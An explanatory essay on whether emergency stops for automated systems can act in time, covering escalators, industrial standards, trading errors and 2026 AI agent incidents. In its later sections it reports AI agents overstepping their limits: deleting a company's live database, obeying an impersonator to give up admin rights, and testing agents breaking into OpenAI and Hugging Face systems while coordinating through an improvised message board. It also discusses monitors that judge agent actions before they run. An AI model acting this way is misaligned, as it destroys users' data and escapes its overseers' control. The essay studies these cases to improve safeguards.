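# Emergency stops for automated systems: whether the people or mechanisms that may stop a system can do so in time

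## What an emergency stop is and when it counts as a control

An emergency stop immediately halts a machine or automated process, outside its normal operation, to prevent harm or cut it short. The most familiar example is a red button, but a train's brake cord is also an emergency stop, as is the command a company uses to withdraw a computer program's access to the company's bank account. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, notes that Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes as early as 1893, and that legislators now write stop functions into rules for artificial intelligence too. But a stop protects people only if the people allowed to use it can do so before the harm is complete, a condition that is easy to overlook because the device itself usually works.

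### Two accidents at one escalator

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. The moving steps caught his clothing and pulled it tight around his throat. The escalator had a marked stop button beside it. Surveillance video, as Perez recounts from press reports, shows riders passing for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button; two pulled at him briefly and moved on. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that a passer-by called 911 after roughly 18 minutes. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

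The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, took the escalator out of service and inspected it. Inspectors found no defects, according to The Asia Business Daily's *18 Minutes Until 911 Call*. The Thaiger, a news site, reported in Thai that the employee on duty had clocked in at 4:45, started every escalator, checked that each ran normally and then gone to open other parts of the station.

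The MBTA afterwards ran a campaign reminding riders that they could press the buttons. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. The rider ahead of her pressed the emergency stop, as WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reported, and the woman's hand was injured. Perez, again relying on press reports, puts the delay at about two minutes.

It is hard to tell how much of the difference the campaign explains. In July another rider stood directly in front of the victim, while in February people were passing on the staircase alongside. Passengers had also used these buttons before any campaign. CBS News' *MBTA Says Inspectors Checked Escalator 3 Weeks Before It Malfunctioned* reported that a passenger found and pressed the red button when an escalator at the MBTA's Back Bay station ran backwards in 2021, an accident that sent nine people to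 hospital. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes an entrapment in June 2026 in which passers-by pressed the stop button and rescuers freed the person unhurt. The campaign may have prompted them to act, or news coverage of a death may have.

Psychologists who commented on the video of the February incident spoke of the bystander effect, the tendency of each person in a group to leave the helping to someone else. That fits the people who walked on, but not the two who took hold of the man and pulled. Those two saw the danger and tried to help, but did the wrong thing. Telling people where the stop button is and that they may press it could help prevent that mistake, but it would do less to change the behavior of someone who has already decided to leave the helping to others.

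The emergency stop button worked in both accidents, so the device itself does not explain why one killed a man and the other hurt a woman's hand.

### The parts of a stop

A stop rule is an instruction to halt or restrict a system when a named condition, called the trigger, occurs. A person or a sensor must be able to observe the trigger. At Davis the rule amounts to "stop the escalator if it has caught someone", and the trigger is a person at the bottom who cannot get free.

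Stop authority is permission to halt the system, and the holder is whoever or whatever has that permission. The MBTA said that "any member of the public can stop an escalator" on its system, in a statement carried by Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA que dejó un hombre* (2026). Elsewhere the holder may be an employee who happens to be nearby. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *2026.06.05 Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026) records that a rider fell face first on a moving escalator and that a security guard at the bottom moved quickly to turn it off.

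The holder of an emergency stop can also be a mechanism. At Harvard station, a woman lost consciousness during a seizure and fell on an escalator, which caught her clothes. An automatic shut-off stopped the escalator when it jammed, police told The Harvard Crimson (*Woman Falls Down Subway Escalator*). She was seriously injured even though the device worked as designed. An automatic holder can respond only to the condition it senses, in this case a jam, which occurred after she had fallen.

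The containment action is what the holder does to stop or restrict the system, such as cutting the power, closing a valve or cancelling a password. It should leave the system in a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing further harm. A stopped escalator is safe enough, but a chemical plant may be dangerous after its power is cut, because the process controls heat, pressure and reacting material that an abrupt halt can release. Plant designers therefore set the order of shutdown in advance, and they commonly design the process to move towards its safe state whenever power or a signal fails.

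Even an escalator can be dangerous to stop suddenly. For ordinary halts, engineers use a glide stop, which slows the steps over a distance of up to 60 inches (about a metre and a half) so that riders keep their footing. An emergency stop takes effect at once and can throw people. For that reason, Washington's transit authority once avoided drawing attention to its emergency stop buttons, fearing that pranksters would press them. Perez recounts that it ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. The buttons had worked just as well before the signs went up, but far fewer people knew they could use them.

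### Reachability

An emergency stop is reachable when a person or mechanism allowed to use it can complete all five steps, from noticing the trigger to confirming the halt, before the harm becomes intolerable.

1. Detect. The holder notices the trigger and recognises it for what it is.
2. Decide and prove authority. The holder concludes that the rule applies and, where the system demands it, shows a right to act. An escalator button accepts any hand. A computer system usually demands a login.
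3. Invoke. The holder carries out the containment action: presses the button, sends the command, pulls the plug.
4. Take effect. The machinery or the program actually ceases, or comes under the restriction.
5. Verify. The holder confirms the halt from some evidence other than having pressed the button.

On an escalator, confirming that it has stopped takes no effort, because the steps have visibly stopped moving. Nobody has to prove they are authorized to stop it, so a stranger can rescue someone, but a prankster can also make someone fall. Computer systems can be open in the same way. Perez describes an AI agent that obeyed when a stranger told it to delete its files, hand over its administrator rights and shut down. The stranger passed for the owner just by copying the owner's display name.

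Each step depends on the one before it, so doing one well does not make up for failing at another. In February at least some riders detected the trouble and two decided to act, but the process failed at invocation. Once the employee pressed the button, the stop took effect and was verified almost immediately. A faster motor brake or a better-engineered switch would have saved only a second or so out of more than twenty minutes.

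### What reachability is not

A shutdown mechanism does not by itself give anyone control, although it is the condition most easily mistaken for control. Davis is the clearest example, and Perez gives a hypothetical one. An AI agent controls a connected kitchen oven and lets it overheat, and the only person in the room is a child who has no account and doesn't understand the system. The off button in the owner's phone app works perfectly, but the app and the person who can log in to it are both somewhere else, so no one in the room can use it to stop the oven.

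A legal right to order a shutdown is also different from an emergency stop. On 12 June 2026 the United States government directed Anthropic, an AI company, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government never published the directive or its legal basis, and Anthropic contested it. Even if the legal basis was sound, the order called for a containment action that nobody could perform, and the only one available was far broader than the order.

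A larger set of cases also shows that the right to stop a system and the ability to stop it do not always go together. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories independently code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 for analysis. In about 80 per cent of these, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but had not happened, what was missing depended on the kind of harm. With informational, economic and societal harms such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone usually had a practical way to intervene but nobody had clear authority to use it. With vehicles, robots and autonomous agents, the technical means were mostly absent. The proportions deserve less weight than the pattern, because they rest on two models' judgements, made from incident reports, about what might have been done. The pattern is what one would expect if organisations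 had to secure authority and capacity separately.

Organisations often rely on a person watching a screen to stop a system. People who monitor a process but almost never have to intervene grow less attentive, and many defer to a machine even when it is wrong. Perez discusses a survey of 41 human-oversight policies by Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, who concluded that such policies depend on a check people cannot perform.

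Training does not fully solve this problem. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing and go around when the approach is unstable, meaning that the aircraft's speed, height or path is outside set limits. The pilot has instruments that show when this happens, undisputed authority to go around, and direct control of the aircraft. Yet a 2017 project of the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety body, found that only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches end in the required go-around. Most of the others presumably land without incident, which may be part of the reason why pilots continue. Even so, 3 per cent is a very poor rate for a mandatory stop, and pilots are among the most carefully trained of all the people who monitor systems.

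### What engineers mean by an emergency stop

In factories, the term has a narrower meaning, defined by two international standards. One of them, ISO 13850, covers the emergency stop function on machinery. It requires that a single human action initiate the stop and that the stop override all other functions of the machine. The first requirement lets a person invoke the stop with one press, without going through a menu or confirmation box. The second keeps the machine's own program from preventing the stop from taking effect, but neither requirement helps if nobody presses the button.

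The companion standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines and sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power.

| Stop category | What happens | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Immediate removal of power | Pulling the plug on a kitchen blender |
| 1 | A controlled stop, then removal of power | Choosing "shut down" on a desktop computer, which closes its programs, saves its settings and then switches itself off |
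| 2 | A controlled stop with the power kept on | Waiting at a red light with the engine running and a foot on the brake |

The category numbers do not rank stops from best to worst. Category 0 requires the least of the machine, because cutting the power does not depend on working software. But moving parts coast, as the blender's blades do, and anything the power was holding up may fall. Category 1 stops the machine more gently, provided that the control system keeps working long enough to carry out the stop. A frozen computer cannot finish shutting down, so its owner pulls the plug, which is a category 0 stop.

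Category 2 is useful for pauses because the machine can resume at once. For the same reason, it is unsuitable for emergencies, and machinery rules accept only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. The distinction also applies fairly well to software, although the standard was not written for it. A paused program usually keeps its passwords, its network connections and its place in the work, so pausing it is much more like a category 2 stop than a category 0 stop.

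### A stop inside a computer system

An escalator's stop button, its motor and the danger are all within a few metres of one another, but software separates them. For example, a company might use an agent to pay its invoices. An agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it use tools, accounts and files over many steps. This one reads incoming invoices, matches them to orders and pays the suppliers.

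The model only writes a request, such as "transfer 4,200 euros to this supplier", and an ordinary program that holds the bank credentials makes the payment. Perez attaches great importance to this division because the program is conventional software. Cancelling its credentials or cutting its connection will stop it, whatever the model writes next.

That program, the queue of approved payments and the connection to the bank all belong to the back end, the servers and programs that carry out actions. The control plane is the part of the system that people use to configure, start and stop it. Here it stores the spending limits, the list of accounts the agent may use and a setting for whether the agent is running. The accountant sees only a web page with a Pause button, and that page only passes her request to the control plane.

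Suppose at ten o'clock she notices the agent has paid the same supplier twice. She presses Pause, the control plane changes its setting, and the page shows "Paused". The back end checks that setting each time it picks up a new invoice, so it picks up no more. Thirty approved payments are still waiting in the queue. A payment that failed earlier is due for another attempt at 10:15. A file of transfers went to the bank at 9:58, and the bank will execute it at noon. These are all in-flight work, meaning actions the system has already begun, queued or handed to another system by the time someone orders the stop.

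In this design the Pause button affects only new invoices. The thirty queued payments will still go out and the retry will still run, while the page correctly shows that the agent has paused. The accountant has detected the problem, decided to stop the agent and invoked the stop, so she has good reason to believe that she is finished. If she also cancels the program's bank credential, the queued payments and the retry will fail. But the program no longer controls the file from 9:58, so to stop it she has to reach the bank before noon and persuade someone there that she is entitled to recall it.

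## How much time a stop has

At 10:15 the payment program will retry a failed payment, and the accountant can prevent that only if she finishes everything she has to do before then. Every emergency stop has a time budget, the time between the trigger and intolerable harm, and the steps of the stop have to fit inside it:

detect + decide + authenticate + invoke + take effect < time budget

To authenticate is to prove a right to act. Each term should be the longest time the step could plausibly take, because a stop that is fast enough on average may sometimes be too slow.

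Suppose (the times are invented) that the duplicate payment appears in the company's account at 9:55, which gives the accountant 20 minutes, until 10:15. She notices it at 10:00, takes three minutes to confirm that it is an error, two to log in, and one to press Pause and have the setting change. It is now 10:06 and she has nine minutes left, but Pause does not affect retries. She discovers this at 10:10 by looking at the queue, then takes six minutes to find a colleague who can cancel the bank credential. The colleague cancels it at 10:16, a minute too late.

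If the first attempt may fail, the budget therefore has to hold more:

detect + decide + authenticate + first attempt + check + second attempt < time budget

An attempt here means invoking the stop and waiting for it to take effect. A holder who skips the check saves four minutes but doesn't find out whether a second attempt is needed. Preparation helps more than skipping the check. If the accountant had known whom to call, the second attempt might have taken two minutes, and the credential would have stopped working by 10:12.

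### The same sum in a chemical plant and beside a robot

Engineers used this inequality long before anyone applied it to software agents. In functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with automatic protection, the time to detect a fault plus the time to reach a safe state must be less than the time the process allows, as Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* explains.

For chemical plants and refineries, the international standard IEC 61511 uses the process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, published by the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, defines it as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. EEMUA adds that the safety system should be quick enough even under worst-case conditions.

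A stop may get only a small part of the process safety time. Suppose a valve jams and the pressure in a vessel rises from 10 bar by 0.1 bar each second. The vessel can withstand 16 bar, so the process safety time is 60 seconds. The shutdown system acts only at its trip point of 13 bar, which the pressure reaches after 30 seconds. The refining magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) counts only the time after the trip point as available for the response, which here is 30 seconds. Instrumentation Tools' *Interlock System Response Time*, a discussion on an engineers' forum, recommends finishing within half the time allotted to a safeguard, because estimates of that time are uncertain. If the sensor and the controller take one second each and the shut-off valve takes ten, the stop takes 12 seconds, which is within the resulting limit of 15.

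The response may not always fit within the available time. In *Specifying SIF Response Time*, Dearden warns that response times grow as equipment ages, possibly unevenly, and that designers should allow for this from the start. If deposits slowed the valve to 14 seconds, the total response time would rise to 16 seconds. Lowering the trip point would give the system more time, but ordinary swings in pressure would then shut the plant down more often.

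Beside a robot, engineers convert the time budget into a distance. A laser scanner or a light curtain (a row of beams) stops the robot when someone crosses a boundary, and the person must not reach the robot while it is still moving. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855, the standard for placing such devices, gave the minimum distance as

S = K × T + C

where K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the total time from the sensor's response to the end of the danger, and C is an allowance for how far a hand or arm can pass the boundary before the sensor responds. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) replaced that edition. The current formula is S = K × T + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z, in which D<sub>DS</sub> is the reaching distance that C used to cover and Z covers such things as measurement error.

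DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the German accident insurers, calculates how far a sensor's detection boundary must be from a robot that takes 0.3 seconds to stop. A person walking towards the robot at 1,600 millimetres a second covers 480 millimetres in that time. A forearm can reach 388 millimetres through the boundary unseen. Another 50 millimetres allow for error in locating the person, and 55 for the size of object the sensor can detect. The boundary must therefore be at least 973 millimetres from the danger. If the sensor detects only objects of 70 millimetres or more, a whole outstretched arm could pass unseen, and the distance grows to 1,450 millimetres. A worn brake that added a tenth of a second to the stopping time would add only 160 millimetres.

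Engineers measure the stopping time, T, ten times and use the highest result, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment. The United States uses practically the same speed, 63 inches a second, for hands approaching a mechanical press, according to OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*. The calculation assumes that the person is walking or reaching. ISO excludes running, jumping and falling, so someone who trips towards the robot may reach it before it stops.

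### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost more than $460 million because it took about 45 minutes to stop one of its own programs. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, reconstructed that morning's events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

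In the last days of July, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that ran SMARS, its program for sending orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still had old code, named Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a new type of customer order happened to activate it. Power Peg had used a counter to stop trading once the customer's order was filled, but Knight moved that counter in 2005 and never retested Power Peg without it.

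At about 8:01 a.m. an internal system began sending Knight staff e-mails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Anyone who had acted on the first one would have had about 89 minutes before the harmful trading began.

When the market opened, the eighth server began repeatedly sending orders for customers whose orders it had already filled. Senior staff saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts at the open, so the firm probably detected the problem quickly. Deciding what to do was much harder. The account collected positions from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where these came from. Their monitoring tool showed trades only after execution, fell behind when trading was heavy and did not display the limits that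 people were supposed to enforce. Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, and they looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading.

In one attempted repair, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers also still held Power Peg, and further customer orders then activated it there. The inequality that allows time for a second attempt assumes that a failed first attempt only uses up time. Knight's failed attempt also increased the harm, which shortened whatever time remained.

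SMARS made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. Staff could have disconnected it without knowing why it was malfunctioning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how people might lose control of AI systems, describes intervention as a sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, but notes that a precautionary shutdown can come before anyone understands the problem. Staff had a reason to hesitate, because SMARS normally handled about one per cent of all trading in listed American shares and customers were relying on it. But an interruption would probably have cost far less than the faulty trading.

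A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10.2 million a minute. The table compares a constant loss at that rate with a hypothetical case in which staff removed the good code at minute 20 and the loss then grew eight times as fast, because all eight servers were malfunctioning equally.

| Stop at | Loss at a constant rate | Saved | Loss if the rate rose eightfold at minute 20 | Saved |
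|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 5 | $51 million | $409 million | $10 million | $450 million |
| Minute 15 | $153 million | $307 million | $31 million | $429 million |
| Minute 45 | $460 million | – | $460 million | – |

The right-hand columns show how much the answer depends on the rate. They are not estimates, because the SEC's order does not give the time of the removal. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than ten per cent, so later trades took place at prices the earlier ones had distorted. Halting SMARS would also not have set the size of the loss at that minute, because Knight would still have had to get rid of shares it did not want.

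How long Knight had to stop its system depends on what it regarded as intolerable. If that was a loss of $50 million, people had about five minutes at the constant rate. But Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the positions in that account, and by the end it held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If those positions grew at an even pace, they would have passed the limit in less than a second. Only an automatic control could have enforced the limit. Knight had not connected one, although it did have automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading group.

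### Three ways harm can grow

Some harm grows by the same amount every minute, as Knight's losses do in the constant-rate calculation. In such cases, a late stop still prevents further harm, and someone willing to tolerate twice as much harm has twice as long to act.

Delay does more damage when harm accelerates. A loss that starts at $1,000 and doubles every five minutes reaches $8,000 after 15 minutes and $512,000 after 45, with half of that total lost in the last five minutes. Tolerating twice the loss gives the holder only five more minutes, however large the loss already is. A company that sets its time budget from the first few minutes of such an incident will badly overestimate how long it has.

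A single irreversible act, such as wiping the only copy of a database, does all its harm at once, so a stop that comes a second late can at most prevent the next one. Knight could not simply withdraw a trade once it had gone through, but there were millions of trades, so the harm grew minute by minute and an earlier stop would have prevented the later ones.

AI agents can do great damage in a single act. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, examined 695 reported incidents and classified 60 as failures that people could see but had no meaningful chance to stop before they took effect. They caution that such counts describe the public record, not how often these failures happen.

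### Can any stop be fast enough for an irreversible act?

There is a simple argument that it cannot, if the stop is reactive, meaning that it waits for something to go wrong:

1. A reactive stop begins only when its trigger occurs.
2. The first observable sign of the harm is the act itself.
3. The harm is complete as soon as the system performs the act.
4. Every stop takes some time.

Premises 2 and 3 imply that the time budget is zero. The steps in a stop take some time (premise 4), so the stop fails however fast its parts are. A check before the act avoids this problem because the act has to wait for it. The check can take a minute or a day, as long as the people who want the work done accept the delay.

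The first premise follows from what "reactive" means, and the fourth is hard to dispute. The second is not always true, because an agent may do something suspicious several steps before the destructive act, which gives a stop that reacts to the earlier sign some time to work. But such signs are hard to catch at the right moment. *StepShield* (2026) tested detectors on recorded sessions of coding agents and found that one with 847 rules caught 86 per cent of violations, yet timed its alerts no better than chance, because most went off on harmless code before the violation. *StepSafe* (2026) has monitors judge each proposed action while it can still be blocked, and gives them no credit for preventing harm if they intervene after the last preventable action. Blocking a proposed action is a check before the act, so this approach supports the argument's conclusion.

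The third premise fails when someone can still reverse the act. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, and the backups stored with it. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds. He alerted Railway, which hosted the data, within ten minutes, but after 30 hours he still did not know whether he would get the data back.

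Railway customers who deleted a database through the website could already undo this for 48 hours, but the agent had sent its command through the programming interface, where deletion was immediate. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab describes both routes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane's ten minutes were far too long for the programming interface, but would have left more than 47 hours to undo a deletion made through the website. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). Like moving the boundary outward for a robot, the delay gives people more time to intervene.

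The delay postpones the commit point, the moment after which the system that started an action can no longer withdraw it. The accountant's transfer file also has a later commit point, because the bank will not execute it until noon. The argument therefore holds only for acts whose commit point comes immediately, and people can be wrong about which acts those are. Railway recovered PocketOS's data, but a support employee had told another customer that month that deletion through the programming interface was permanent (Railway, *Postgress volume lost*, 2026), so a customer could not have planned on recovery.

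Recalling an action also doesn't undo all of its harm. PocketOS was down for 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, and its customers needed the software to run their businesses. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which sorts agents' actions by how far people can reverse them, says that an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. If people can undo the deletion, it becomes a case of steady harm, in which each minute of lost service adds to the damage and the data can be saved only until a deadline.

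Someone also has to arrange the recall beforehand. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for coordinating several agents, has each tool save what it will need to reverse an action before taking it, because deleting a database, for example, destroys the information needed to rebuild it. The design offers no way to reverse external e-mails or payments. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, found that few systems can undo effects outside themselves. Protection against an irreversible act therefore has to be in place before the act, and it can be a delay or a saved copy as well as a check.

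Where none of these can make the act reversible, the check is the only safeguard, and experiments suggest that it works fairly well. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examined what agents do when a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. Many "corrected" work that had been right, sometimes by deleting it. One remedy blocked destructive commands until the agent cited new evidence that others could check or the user confirmed a second time. In runs with two models, it cut these needless corrections by about 72 per cent. Where a deletion is final, the remaining cases still matter because no later stop can undo them.

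## Noticing that the system must be stopped

Every stop that reacts to a trigger depends on someone or something noticing the trigger. Detection is complete only when a person or mechanism allowed to stop the system receives a signal it can act on. A log does not provide such a signal, because it stores events for someone to read later, often after the harm is done. Many alerts do not provide one either, such as the 97 e-mails that Knight Capital's staff generally did not read.

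In the invoice example, a message to the accountant's phone would count as detection if it told her that a supplier had received 4,200 euros twice, that more payments were waiting and that she could suspend them. A line in the payment log that shows the same supplier twice is only a record. If the message goes to a colleague who has no right to pause the agent, the detection time also includes the time the colleague needs to find the accountant.

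### Alarm floods

An alarm flood is a burst of alarms that arrive faster than operators can deal with them. On the morning of 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disrupted the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Operators spent about five hours trying to bring the plant back to normal before an explosion and fires injured 26 people. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

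EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems, treats one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable in normal running and one every five minutes as manageable. In the ten minutes after a serious upset, an operator should be able to manage up to about ten. ISA-18.2, the American standard, defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. At Milford Haven, alarms arrived at 25 times that rate. Even at 30 seconds to read each one and decide what to do, an operator would have needed more than two hours for the 275 alarms.

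The operators also lacked useful information. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, records that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and that the screens gave no overview of the process. It also lists attempts to keep the unit running when the operators should have shut it down. Someone who works through alarms one at a time is likely to treat each as a separate fault to repair. But the rate of alarms was itself evidence that the plant was out of control. An operator could recognise that without reading all 275 alarms, and a stop rule could use the rate as a trigger.

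### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. Their notices describe which warnings appeared that morning and who saw them.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a trader who typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for their value. A price feed had failed, so the order program multiplied the quantity by minus one instead of by the index price. The one box that the trader used to check the total therefore showed –58,000,000, which looked like the expected figure.

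At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of them concerned hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader dismissed all the others with one click, without reading them. Reading all 711 at one a second would have taken nearly 12 minutes. The warning about the total value of the basket did not give the value, because the program lacked the market data to calculate it.

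The hard blocks removed $248 billion of the order. Another window then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and asked for a final confirmation, and the trader clicked OK. That window was short and the figure was correct, so the length of the earlier list cannot fully explain why the trader went ahead. The trader had already checked the total and may have seen no reason to check it again.

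Selling began at 08:56:40, and within six seconds the trading system produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally watched for these alerts had handed over to another desk eight minutes earlier because of staff leave. The covering desk did not escalate the alerts. Its staff were answering clients who asked why the market was falling, and they phoned other trading desks and checked newswires to find out. At first they did not connect the fall with an order from their own firm.

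A third team was watching for disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about orders that the trading system had suspended. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 09:31, after the trader had cancelled the order at 09:10:30. It received no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader noticed the error only at 09:07, after opening a program on another screen that showed the desk's overall exposure. The trader expected a positive figure of about $1.1 billion but saw a negative one of $800 million that was growing rapidly. By then, about ten of the nearly 14 minutes of selling had passed. Cancelling the order took several attempts, and the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time it was cancelled. The firm lost $48 million.

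The PRA records that Citigroup had already recognised, after a smaller trading error in 2018, that it should rank alerts by order size and by risk. Its monitoring tool had not ranked them, so staff worked through them in sequence.

### How sure the holder must be

A holder who waits for certainty will often stop too late, but needless stops also cost money and can be dangerous. Suppose a stop costs C whether or not the danger is real, and prevents harm H if it is. If p is the probability that the trigger is real, stopping is worthwhile on average when

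p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H

The holder should stop the system when the probability that the trigger is real exceeds the cost of a needless stop divided by the harm that a stop can still prevent. If a stop costs $20,000 and would prevent $10 million of harm, the threshold is 0.2 per cent. Someone who waited until the danger was more likely than not would wait far too long. A holder who spends time gathering evidence may become more certain, but by then a stop may prevent less harm.

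People can easily overestimate p, because even a good detector's alarms can be mostly false when the hazard is rare. Suppose a hazard occurs in one hour out of 10,000, and a detector catches it 99 per cent of the time but gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe hours. In a million hours, the detector would catch 99 of 100 hazards and give 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real. Staff would get a false alarm roughly every four days and a real one about every 14 months.

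With a threshold of 0.2 per cent, each of these alarms justifies a stop, even though about 99 stops in 100 will be needless. If a stop would avert only $1 million, the threshold rises to 2 per cent and the alarm alone is not enough. If a second detector had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, the danger would be real about half the time when both sounded. If a voltage dip can set off both, their agreement is much weaker evidence of danger.

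### Automatic trips and human judgement

An automatic trip stops the system at every alarm. A person can investigate first, which prevents many needless stops but takes time and leads to some mistakes. The table continues the example over a million hours, with each stop costing $20,000. It assumes that the person correctly judges nine out of ten real alarms and nine out of ten false ones.

| Who decides | Stops | Hazards stopped in time | Net benefit at $1 million a hazard | Net benefit at $10 million a hazard |
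|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trip | 10,098 | 99 | –$103 million | $788 million |
| Person, always in time | 1,089 | 89 | $67 million | $869 million |
| Person, too late for half the hazards | 1,089 | 45 | $23 million | $424 million |

If the person always has time to check, human judgement is better for both hazards because it avoids about 9,000 needless stops. If half the checks take too long, the automatic trip is much better for the $10 million hazard, but for the $1 million hazard it is still worse than having no stop. A person who has seen 99 false alarms for every real one may also judge correctly less than nine times in ten.

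An automatic trip is most justified when a simple measurement can identify the danger and there is little time to ask anyone. Since 2013, the order program at Citigroup's New York desk had automatically cancelled any basket above a fixed total value, which was $4 billion in 2022. That limit was nearly 70 times the sale the London trader intended and less than a hundredth of the one the trader entered, so almost any limit between the two would have worked. The FCA concluded that this block would have prevented the incident, but Citigroup had not installed it in London.

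Human judgement works best on evidence that nobody thought to include in a rule. The London trader knew what the desk had just sold to a client and what the hedge was for, and so could tell that a negative exposure of $800 million was wrong. An exposure of that size might have been normal on another day.

A company can also have the system pause automatically and let a person decide whether to resume. Citigroup's trading software suspended 242 of the mistaken orders, worth $163 billion, and monitoring staff had the authority to release them. Suspending an order for a few minutes does less harm than cancelling it, so under the stop rule it needs less evidence.

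Such a control still needs a sensible limit. One Citigroup control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by 15 per cent. The firm had raised that limit from 5 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually volatile, and did not review it until after the incident. On the day of the incident, the control suspended only eight orders.

### How long detection took in the AI incidents of 2026

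Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills compromised parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Perez notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own agents on 20 July.

In a technical report published in August, OpenAI also said that its staff or monitoring tools had noticed related activity at least three times before the attack.

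| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's account mentions no stop |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity, and responders traced it to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
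| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal service | They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity led responders to another run of the test | They investigated and soon stopped the active tests |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, and contacted the company | OpenAI blocked the test from running at all |

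On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, the alert reached people who could respond, so detection had largely succeeded. The failure came when they decided that the run could continue. Pausing a test would probably have caused little disruption, and under the stop rule even a small chance of serious harm would have justified it. But the staff did not know how large the harm could be. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet see the significance of the messages between agents, and accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

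Agents intruding on OpenAI's own infrastructure set off the alert on 19 July, so it did not come from the attack on Hugging Face either. Responders discovered the connection to that attack while investigating the intrusion. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face about the break-in on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. For several days, Hugging Face knew about the attack but could defend only its own systems, while OpenAI could have shut down the agents but didn't know they were responsible.

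There were plenty of records. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Perez's summary of an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems. OpenAI itself hosted the service they used. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions by the intruders over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. If each had raised an alert, a person on duty would have received about 27 every ten minutes, which is a flood under ISA-18.2.

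The outside investigation does little to confirm how OpenAI handled the warnings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Every entry in the table falls outside that week, so the detection times come mainly from OpenAI itself.

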